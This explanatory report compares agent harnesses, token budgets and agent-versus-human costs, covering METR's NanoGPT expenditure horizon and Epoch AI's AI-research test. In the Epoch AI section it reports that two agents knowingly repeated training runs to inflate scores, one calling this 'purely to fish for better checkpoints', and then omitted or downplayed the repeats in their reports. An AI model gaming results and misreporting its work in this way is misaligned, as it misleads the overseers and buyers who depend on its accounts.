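Every call to the model begins with fixed text from the harness, mainly instructions and tool descriptions. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports 12,800 tokens of this text per call in Claude Code and 240 in a basic harness with one tool. Over 100 turns, that alone adds up to 1.28 million tokens in Claude Code and 24,000 in the basic harness.

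The harness also affects how much each turn adds to the history and how many turns the model takes. With F tokens of fixed text, the earlier formula for a run of n turns that each add a tokens becomes

nF + a × n(n + 1)/2

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. In their setup, Claude Code had 16,600 tokens of fixed text and mini-SWE-agent had 800. On hard software repairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 turns in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If every turn had added 2,000 tokens to the context, and the model had reread the whole context each turn, the totals would have been 12.6 million tokens in Claude Code and 20.1 million in mini-SWE-agent. In the actual runs with this model, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses, despite its short instructions.

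A harness's own token counter can be inaccurate. On 50 command-line tasks, Vats and Golev reported that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another harness, Goose, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. But their figures for Goose with one of the models imply about 13,000 tokens per task over 18 turns, or some 700 per turn. That is implausibly few for an agent that rereads its history, so Goose's counter probably missed most of the rereading, and the true gap is probably smaller. Evaluators comparing harnesses should therefore take token counts from the model provider's records.

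### Crossing models with harnesses

In a crossed design, every model runs in every harness on the same tasks. The evaluator gives each model-harness pair the same high token cap, counting rule and message about the budget, and runs it at least twice. The evaluator then plots a capability curve for each pair and compares the curves at several shared budgets, using the summary measures described for models. One of the harnesses should be very simple, to show what the model achieves just by working longer.

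At any one budget, the evaluator can then split the scores into parts, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) does for medical tasks:

score = μ + α(model) + β(harness) + γ(model, harness) + ε(run)

Here μ is the average of all scores, α is how far a model's average lies from μ, and β is how far a harness's average lies from μ. The interaction γ is what remains of a particular model-harness pair's average after subtracting μ, α and β, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. The invented scores below show why the interaction matters.

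| | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% |
| Model B | 55% | 45% |

Both harnesses average 57.5%, so β is zero for each. But Y raises model A's score by 10 points and lowers model B's by 10, so the interaction term is plus or minus 5 points in each cell. An evaluator who tested only model A would have recommended Y for all models.

Differences between harnesses can be compared with differences between repeated runs of the same harness. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, Liu and Han found that changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Rerunning the same harness also altered 13%, while changing the model altered 26%. No harness led consistently across the seven models.

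The harnesses still differed with particular models. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of tasks, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. Part of the Qwen deficit probably arose because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. Raising the limit increased OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, although chance could explain a gain of that size.

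Studies that test several models in several harnesses disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the range of model effects across its benchmarks was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found the opposite on 100 software tasks, where the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. The models' scores in the second study had a typical spread of only about 1.5 points, so even a modest harness effect was large by comparison. Such ratios depend heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers chose.

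Task difficulty also affects the comparison. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in each of three harnesses on 642 software tasks. The harness explained 0.3% of the variance in success, and the model explained 2.7%. Two of the models solved more than 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for the harness or the model to make a difference. Token use still varied, with Kimi K3 using 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in a harness called Pi.

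A shared budget can create a gap between harnesses that would otherwise score the same. With no common limit, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved about 83% of Liu and Han's larger task set in each of three harnesses. They then counted a run as a failure if it had used more than about 7,900 output tokens, the median across all three harnesses, a limit the agents didn't know about. The score fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. Harnesses in which the model typically used fewer output tokens scored higher, so a comparison at that one budget would mostly have measured how few tokens the model used in each.

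### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, METR checked whether its simple harnesses were understating models' time horizons. Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models, and some readers expected these products to do much better. METR compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a basic loop of acting and reading the result, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, the harness described earlier that rates several possible actions before each step. Each model had the same token budget per run whichever harness it used: 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5.

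METR judged the differences by drawing many random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the horizons for each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was ahead in most samples, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR had also tried the products with a few other models, including Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and seen no major improvement.

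The test was demanding for the two products because it compared each with the METR harness that seemed better for its model in preliminary measurements (ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5). But time horizons have wide margins of error, so the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a moderate one.

Harnesses with equal token caps may also use different numbers of tokens. METR worried that Claude Code and Codex might need more tokens, so it reran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with 32 million. It did not repeat the check for Codex. METR also tested Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better at using Codex, though it doubted that switching models would more than double the horizon.

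METR's adaptations of the products were also rough. GPT-5 often ended its work in Codex by offering further help, although no user was present. In one task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of them on a script that failed to print the results. METR thought extra prompting, such as telling agents not to give up early, could improve the products moderately.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

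Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Most runs used a harness designed for the benchmark, but the team also used the same "generalist" harness on three of the benchmarks. They discarded one specialised harness because its prompt contained examples from the test.

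The leaderboard plots accuracy against cost and draws a frontier through the best options. A user can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another, so the frontier includes mixtures. If one agent scores 40% for $1 per task and another scores 60% for $5, sending half the tasks to each gives an average of 50% for $3 per task. An agent that scores 48% for $3 is therefore below the frontier.

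On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier. The most expensive run was on the frontier for one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it for seven. The models and prices are from 2025, so these winners are out of date.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared low and high reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The paper's abstract describes this as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the finding because the 21 include ties. For Anthropic's models, high effort meant a reasoning budget of only 4,096 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger budgets that agents now use.

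The specialised harness beat the generalist one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. But the generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. The comparisons did not hold spending equal, so these figures cannot show how much of the extra accuracy came from extra tokens.

The leaderboard's most striking example has a similar problem. On a web-browsing benchmark, testing one harness with GPT-5 cost $171 and testing another with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, for accuracies only two percentage points apart. The ninefold difference in cost therefore combines the effects of model and harness.

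### Cost differences of up to 100 times

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data, which by then covered 18 models. They drew a separate frontier for each harness and compared the cost of reaching the same accuracy. In some cases, switching from the generalist harness to a specialised one cut that cost about 100-fold. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so the largest differences equal roughly two years of progress in models.

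This need not conflict with the finding that generalist runs were usually cheaper, because Kapoor and colleagues kept the model the same and let accuracy vary, while the reanalysis kept accuracy the same. A specialised harness may use more tokens with any given model and still save a lot of money if it lets a cheap model match an expensive one in the generalist harness. Part of the hundredfold difference may therefore come from being able to use a cheaper model.

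Model rankings also changed between harnesses. On GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, the Kendall correlation between the rankings in two harnesses was only 0.17. This means that about 58% of model pairs, or (1 + 0.17)/2, kept their order, compared with 50% by chance. On CORE-Bench Hard, the correlation between a specialised harness and Claude Code was negative, but the Claude Code results covered only Claude models, so there were few models to rank. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, the order stayed largely the same.

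Gundlach and colleagues also ran a regression on the scores. Cost and benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation, and adding the harness improved the fit more than adding the model did. This comparison is not decisive, because most harnesses appeared on only one benchmark, which makes their effects hard to separate from the benchmark's. Stronger models also tend to cost more, so accounting for cost first may have hidden part of the model's effect.

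### How both findings can be right

METR measured the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete under a generous cap, while the reanalysis measured the cost of reaching a given accuracy. Suppose a model solves a task with 1 million tokens in one harness and 7 million in another. Both runs succeed under METR's 8-million-token cap, so the horizon is the same, but the second uses seven times as many tokens. Liu and Han observed this kind of difference with GLM-5.3-Flash, where each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success rates.

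The baselines also differed. METR used harnesses it had developed for its own tasks, while the reanalysis compared the other harnesses with one generalist harness, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results depend on this choice and that a baseline without tools would have made the other harnesses look far better. Nobody has run METR's harnesses and the leaderboard's generalist harness on the same tasks, so a weak baseline is a plausible but untested explanation.

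The type of task probably matters too. METR's tasks are mostly software and research work, for which a command line is often enough. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in each of three harnesses on assistant tasks that require web search and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in a harness that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, excluding runs affected by a provider fault. Extra work does not seem to explain the gain, since agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt in ReAct and about 9 in the other harness across the five models. ReAct also had different web tools, so we can't attribute the whole 28-point gain to the division of roles.

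Many people explain harness effects by saying that developers train a model and its harness together. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, and Gundlach and colleagues speculate that this could be because Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code, but say they cannot show this with their data. Liu and Han partially tested the explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of their 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which could be chance. They also cite an experiment in which models trained on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. Such training can make a model dependent on a harness, but Opus 5.5 shows little sign of this dependence on software repairs.

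METR suggests that Claude Code and Codex gain little in its tests because people mostly use them interactively and check the work often. This explanation is also untested.

### Harness gains with spending counted

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain web agent with agents that use one of three modules to learn as they go. One module saves workflows, another writes reusable programs and the third records lessons from earlier tasks. Agents with a module could take 10 steps per task. The plain agent could take 15, and its harness removed duplicate text from the web pages it read. The table gives success rates and average tokens per task over three runs of 655 tasks.

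| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 15 steps | 44.8%, 74,000 | 32.7%, 90,000 | 42.1%, 96,000 |
| Saved workflows | 39.3%, 99,000 | 27.0%, 89,000 | 38.0%, 115,000 |
| Reusable programs | 41.0%, 107,000 | 29.0%, 100,000 | 40.2%, 126,000 |
| Recorded lessons | 39.3%, 83,000 | 24.6%, 81,000 | 37.0%, 102,000 |

The plain agent had the highest success rate with all three models and used the fewest tokens with two of them. The modules used tokens to produce their notes or programs, and the agent used more tokens rereading this material at every step.

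A further test with Gemini shows that the modules added little. With 10 steps and the duplicate text left in, the plain agent averaged about 41.4% over the same tasks, roughly equal to the best module, while using about a third fewer tokens. Adding five steps and removing the duplicate text raised the plain agent's average by about three points.

Hajimiri and colleagues matched token use only approximately, through the number of steps. With GPT-5.4 mini, the plain agent used slightly more tokens than two of the modules. Their tasks were also mostly self-contained, so an agent had little to gain from remembering earlier ones. On a smaller set of office tasks, the plain agent tied with the module that records lessons.

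*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, October 2026) measured the token use of four harnesses built around Codex but did not give them equal budgets. It tested them on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. The first was a general harness. The second differed by one instruction, which told the agent to stop and report any difficulty, and a script then told it to continue. The third added automatic restarts after a lost game, and the fourth was designed for ARC-AGI-3. Scores reward solving levels in few moves. Token use is given in millions of weighted tokens for 25 games, with uncached input weighted at a sixth of output and cached input at a sixtieth.

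| Harness | GPT-5.5, high effort | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 27.6%, 9.4 | 50.5%, 16.1 | 89.6%, 15.3 |
| With stop-and-report instruction | 34.9%, 14.2 | 52.4%, 20.2 | 91.0%, 18.0 |
| With automatic restarts as well | 45.9%, 42.2 | 61.4%, 45.5 | 93.3%, 18.9 |
| Designed for ARC-AGI-3 | 53.2%, 64.1 | 71.1%, 63.6 | 97.9%, 26.3 |

In every column, each gain in score came with higher token use. In a rough comparison for GPT-5.5, raising the reasoning effort in the general harness gave a higher score with fewer tokens (50.5% with 16.1 million weighted tokens) than adding the instruction and the restarts at the lower effort (45.9% with 42.2 million). GPT-5.6 Sol was already at the highest effort tested, and the specialised harness raised its score by 8 points while using about 70% more tokens.

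Rodionov does not claim to know whether the harnesses improved the agent's procedure or only made it reason more. Success can also increase token use, because an agent that reaches a new level keeps playing. Separating these explanations would require running the general harness with as many tokens as the specialised one. On TerminalBench, where Rodionov tested only the first two harnesses, the added instruction changed scores by between −1.5 and +2.3 points, with no consistent direction.

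### When to use one harness and when to use several

To predict how an agent will perform in a product, the evaluator should use that product's harness. To compare models or track progress over time, it is better to stick to one version of one simple harness. Popular harnesses are updated more than twice a day, according to research cited by Liu and Han. Running a second harness on some of the tasks will show whether the ranking of models depends on the choice of harness.

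Gundlach and colleagues recommend measuring the most a model can do by trying several harnesses and taking its best result. The harnesses should have equal budgets, and every model should be tried with the same number of them, since each additional try is another chance of a high score. If three harnesses are equally good and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of the three scores will be about 2.5 points too high on average.

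The remedy is to choose the harness on one set of tasks and measure the score on another. *Harness-Bench* (2026) pairs each of ten models with each of seven harnesses and uses held-out tasks to estimate the gain from choosing a harness for each model. Small test sets make such choices unreliable. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference between two harnesses about half the time, while one on 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time.

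## Comparing what agents and humans cost for the same result

A natural way to judge the size of a token budget is to compare its cost with the cost of hiring someone to do the same task. Ten million tokens is a lot for a task that takes a person ten minutes, but not for one that takes a month. At $150 an hour, a person would cost $300 for a two-hour task. If the results are equally good, a $10 agent run is cheap and a $1,000 run is hard to justify.

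Comparing agents with humans requires a common unit, usually money, and the total should include everything the work requires, such as compute for experiments. It also requires two curves, showing what an agent and a person can each achieve at each level of spending.

### Measures built from two curves

Let s_A(x) be the agent's score after x dollars of spending and s_H(x) a person's score after the same spending. METR's July note on capability metrics defines three measures from these curves:

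cost ratio at a fixed score = human cost of reaching the score ÷ agent cost of reaching it

expenditure horizon = the largest x at which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

cost saving = the largest value, over all x, of (human cost of reaching s_A(x)) − x

Suppose the task is to make a program faster. Each 1% speedup costs $2,500 in human labour, while the agent's gains shrink as it spends more. With x in thousands of dollars, the speedups in percent are

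s_H(x) = 0.4x

s_A(x) = 0.8 × √x

| Budget | Agent's speedup | Human's speedup | Human cost of the agent's speedup | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0.4% | 0.1% | $1,000 | $750 |
| $1,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $2,000 | 1.13% | 0.8% | $2,830 | $830 |
| $4,000 | 1.6% | 1.6% | $4,000 | $0 |
| $9,000 | 2.4% | 3.6% | $6,000 | −$3,000 |

The curves cross at $4,000, which is the expenditure horizon. The cost saving is $1,000, reached by spending $1,000 on the agent. After that first $1,000, the next dollar buys more from a person. Splitting a $4,000 budget into $1,000 for the agent and $3,000 for human labour therefore gives a total speedup of about 2.0%, instead of 1.6% from spending it all on either one, provided that the agent's work doesn't make further human progress harder. The cost ratio varies with the result chosen, from 4 for a 0.4% speedup to 2 for 0.8% and 0.67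 for 2.4%.

For tasks with a right answer, METR's note describes the "cost-of-pass", which Erol and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is the expected cost per success on a single problem, calculated by dividing the cost of one attempt by its probability of success. The "frontier cost-of-pass" uses the cheapest option for each problem, whether a model or a human expert.

Suppose a model costs $2 per attempt and solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its cost-of-pass is $20 on the first problem and $200 on the second. If an expert charges $60 for either problem, giving each one to the cheaper option costs $40 per problem on average, compared with $60 for the expert alone and $110 for the model alone. Dividing $2 by the model's average success rate of 5.5% would give about $36, which wrongly suggests that the model is cheaper for both.

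### METR's NanoGPT study

METR introduced the expenditure horizon in July 2026 and estimated it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR asked two prolific contributors how long they had spent on six of their records. They reported 142 hours for a combined improvement of 9.8%, or about 14.5 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, which gave 10 hours per 1%. On the six records with human estimates, the model's total was 37% lower than the contributors', so METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58. Both methods then gave roughly 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an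 hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

This figure is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the cost of a 1% speedup between $1,600 and $3,900. The estimate also leaves out time spent thinking about the contest in general. One contributor put that at about 500 hours over a year in which they set 18 records, or 28 hours per record. Adding 28 hours to each of the six records would nearly double the cost, to about $4,700 per 1%. METR also left out what humans spent on computing, but the two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of their labour.

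METR then ran six models, from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Each started from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments. The harness gave each agent continuous access to 32 processors. Because agents often stopped early, it also prompted them to keep going.

Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If experiments accounted for $8,000 of a $10,000 run, the model cost $2,000, and a comparison that counted only tokens would understate the agent's cost fivefold. METR thinks the agents used the processors inefficiently and would make the same progress for much less money with a better harness.

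Many of the apparent gains were noise. Training time varies slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions of a program will find some that look faster by luck. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. If they were all equally fast and had independent measurement errors, the best would look about three standard errors faster than it really was. METR therefore retested each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, which left both with a horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300, although METR's summary rounds the range for all six to $0–$3,000.

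Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's rate, a human would have charged about $3,750 for the larger speedup, far less than the $10,000 available to the agent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rest came from brittle tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target. The horizons still include these rejected gains. Most of the acceptable changes adjusted existing settings, but the one the maintainer called the "coolest one" was a faster way to load data, which GPT-5.5 found using its training logs.

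The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human labour, as METR's own check showed.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR argues that such changes roughly preserve the ranking of the models and affect the speedup at the crossing less than they affect the horizon. This holds for higher human costs. Dividing Opus 4.8's horizon by the assumed cost gives a speedup of 1.3% at $2,500 and 1.4% at $10,000. But at $1,000 the speedup falls to 0.12%, and GPT-5.5 moves ahead. The $14,400 horizon also exceeds the most any agent could spend, so it depends on an assumption about how the curve would have continued.

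The same arithmetic explains why METR expects a better harness to change the horizon very little. If Opus 4.8 can achieve only a 1.5% speedup, its horizon can't exceed $3,750 even if the agent is free, but its cost saving would then rise to $3,750. An evaluator who wants to measure the benefit of a cheaper harness should therefore report the saving as well as the horizon.

METR lists several other limits. The method works best when progress comes in small, regular steps, because occasional breakthroughs make both curves hard to measure. At least one earlier record in the contest came from an AI, which probably left fewer easy gains for these agents to find. NanoGPT is much smaller than leading models. With only one run per model, luck could account for part of the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

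Agents may also know some of the answers already. In earlier tests that started from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 said it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and used ideas from later records. METR excluded those tests. When questioned, none of the models knew of any records after the March 2026 starting point, but their developers haven't said whether they train on the contest. METR writes in one place that such training would make the horizon too short and in another that it would overstate the agent's ability. Overstating it seems more likely, since the agent would have practised on the same contest.

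The horizon covers only agents working alone. A person who uses an agent sensibly should do at least as well as either would alone, although METR notes that people have sometimes done worse with AI help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to help them speed up a training script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared only the two models, so it can't show how much time either saved over working without AI.

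### Why a second $1,000 may buy less

Even if an agent achieves more than a human for $1,000, running it twice for $2,000 may not achieve twice as much. In the example with two curves, the second $1,000 raised the agent's speedup only from 0.8% to 1.13%.

METR explains this with an "apple-picking" model. Agents pick low apples quickly but can't reach the high ones, while humans are slower but can reach more of the tree. Once an agent has picked the low apples, spending more on it gains little. A second run from the same starting point will mostly find the same apples, and one that continues from the first run's result will find few left. The NanoGPT runs are consistent with this model, since most of GPT-5.5's 650 versions were different combinations of a few settings.

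The model also predicts that an agent's performance relative to humans depends on how much work agents have already done on a problem, but not on how much humans have done. An agent's horizon on the same contest could therefore shrink over time just because other agents have already made the easy improvements.

METR found the same crossover in 2024 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems. Every agent it tested outscored human experts when both had two hours, but the experts outscored the best agents when both had eight. The agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but most of those solutions were no better than the starting point.

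Newer agents seem to get further before their progress stalls. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest about the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score after 24 hours works out to about 41% of the gap, so about half of its progress came later in a run of more than eight days. METR's horizons of up to $3,300 may therefore be too low for the best current agents, but Prime Intellect doesn't give the human costs needed to calculate new ones. Prime Intellect says none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, so even Fable 5 may still have been finding only the easier improvements.

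### Whether longer horizons cost more per hour

Time horizons have grown quickly, but so has the amount of computation that agents use. If the cost of a run grows faster than the length of the tasks, agents could eventually be able to do a week's work, but at a price nobody would pay. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that costs may already be growing faster than task length.

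Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the agent's 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon in human working time. Ord estimates it from a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against the spending allowed per task. The "sweet spot" is the point on a model's curve with the lowest hourly cost. The "saturation point" is where a 10% increase in cost extends the horizon by only 1%.

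At their sweet spots, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs were much higher near the plateau, at $13 for Grok 4, about $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and $350 for o3 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend is partly due to unsustainable spending.

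Ord acknowledges that the chart covers few models and that METR estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from the prices of o1, an expensive older model. The use of o1 prices matters because two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, account for much of the apparent rise. Ord also read the points off the chart without fitting a trend or plotting hourly cost against release date.

A critic of this argument reached the opposite conclusion using METR's records of individual runs. For each model, the critic took successful runs on tasks close to that model's 50% horizon and divided the token cost by what a human would have charged. The median ratio for current frontier models was roughly 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew. Among the tasks a model solved, longer ones also did not cost more relative to human labour.

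The two results differ mainly because Ord divides the spending cap by the horizon, while the critic uses what the runs cost. Suppose an agent solves half of two-hour tasks for $2 each and a few eight-hour tasks for $20 each. A $2 cap would remove the successes on eight-hour tasks and pull the fitted horizon below two hours, so an evaluator needs a $20 cap to measure the full two-hour horizon. Ord's method would then divide $20 by two hours and give a cost of $10 an hour, although the two-hour tasks cost $1 an hour. In METR's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range took a cap of more than $10. The critic estimates that Ord's method overstates the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

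Ord's figures are therefore a better guide to how much an evaluator must spend to find a model's full horizon than to what an hour of its work costs. The 3% figure is also limited because it counts only successes. A model with a 50% success rate averages one failure per success. If failures cost the same as successes, the cost per success is 6% of the human cost. If they cost ten times as much, it is 33%. Including failures raised the costs of o1 and o3 in the critic's data, but it did not produce an upward trend.

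Checking an agent's work could cost more than the tokens. If reviewing each attempt takes a fifth of the time a human would need to do the task, reviewing two attempts for each success adds 40% of the cost of having a human do it. The 3% figure also leaves out computing for experiments, which was most of the cost in the NanoGPT study, so it is a poor guide to the cost of machine-learning research.

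The 3% figure also rests on rough data. For most runs, the critic had only total token counts and assumed an equal split between input and output, although agents usually read far more than they write. The resulting estimates roughly matched the few runs for which METR had recorded exact costs. The human times could also be wrong. ErnestScribbler considered an error in them of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would change the 3% to anything between 1.3% and 7%. In the same analysis, accounting for failed human attempts lengthened horizons by 28% to 47%, which suggests that METR's data understate the cost of human work. These errors would create or hide a rising trend only if they affected newer models or longer tasks differently.

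Selection bias might make long tasks look cheaper than they are, because agents probably solve the cheapest ones first. The critic's best answer is a test that limits spending on each task to a fixed share of its human cost. With limits from a quarter down to a thirty-second of the human cost, horizons still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no limit. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rising spending drives the trend. But the strictest limits left fewer models in the sample, and the critic applied them after the runs had finished.

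Both positions allow for the cost per task to rise as tasks get longer. If an agent costs 3% as much as a person paid $150 an hour, a one-hour task costs $4.50 and a ten-hour task costs $45. The MirrorCode runs described earlier, which used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would take a person weeks, offer a rough check on longer tasks. If that work took 100 hours, the person would cost $15,000. A billion tokens would cost $1,000 at $1 per million, or 7% as much as the person, and $5,000 at $5 per million, or a third as much. For software tasks, the evidence favours the critic, although the ratio for the longest work may be well above 3%.

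Falling prices also limit how long an ability stays expensive. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology. If prices fall tenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, even o3's $350 an hour would drop to the human rate of $120 in less than six months.

### Epoch AI's test of research ability

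The NanoGPT contest rewards many small improvements, but research can also produce new methods. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

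On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%, apparently by reusing older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

As in the NanoGPT study, some of the reported progress was noise. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, and their records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report didn't mention its own repeats at all. A buyer would therefore have to pay someone to check the work, and the agents' cost should include that expense.

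Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably saw the SDPO paper in training but still did not fully match the method. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out the idea, not just coming up with it.

The test can't yield a cost ratio, because no agent reached SDPO's result and Owen and Bye do not give the cost of the human research. The agents' cost of reaching that result is unknown and could be infinite. The comparison is also hard on the agents, because it sets a few agent runs against a human project that is known to have succeeded. Many human researchers with the same processor time might also have failed to match SDPO. A fairer comparison would include the cost of failed human projects, just as the cost per success includes an agent's failed runs.

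Fable 5 came first on Prime Intellect's speedrun but made no real progress here. An expenditure horizon from a contest of small improvements may therefore be weak evidence of what an agent can do when a task requires a new method.

### When agents win at every budget

The expenditure horizon exists only if human progress eventually overtakes the agent's. Suppose an agent achieves any result for a third of what a human would charge. In the speedup example, its curve would be

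s_A(x) = 1.2x

The human curve, 0.4x, never reaches the agent curve, so there is no finite horizon. The cost saving is no longer a single figure either, because it grows with the budget without limit. It is $2,000 on a budget of $1,000 and $20,000 on a budget of $10,000. Even when the curves still cross, the horizon becomes unstable as their slopes get closer, because a small error in either curve can move the crossing a long way.

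The cost ratio is still useful here, and it is 3 for every result. METR identifies it as the human-based measure that remains useful when agents are cheaper throughout. Cost-of-pass can also still be calculated, but its frontier version would use a model's cost for every problem, so human costs would no longer affect it.

The cost ratio cannot be calculated when agents achieve results that no human could reach at any price. For such results, METR suggests measuring the dollars agents need for each further 1% of improvement, as it did for human progress on NanoGPT.

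## Projecting to larger budgets and setting safety thresholds

Safety tests usually cost far less than a determined attacker could spend. AISI paid about $10 per run on its short cyber tasks, even with a cap of 50 million tokens. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, covers weapons programmes with millions of dollars available. A group that spent $1 million on one task would spend about 100,000 times as much as AISI's average run, or more than 16 doublings.

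Agents can increasingly use such sums. Brown's Stanford lecture gives typical working times of seconds for o1, minutes for o3, and hours for the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Harnesses now keep agents working for days or weeks. In the ICML talk, Brown proposes updating both benchmarks and preparedness frameworks (the documents in which companies state which capabilities call for which safeguards) to account for realistic high-compute use. Nobody can test every model at $1 million per task, so evaluators have to test at several affordable budgets, project the results to larger budgets, and state how uncertain the projection is.

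### Projecting a curve upward

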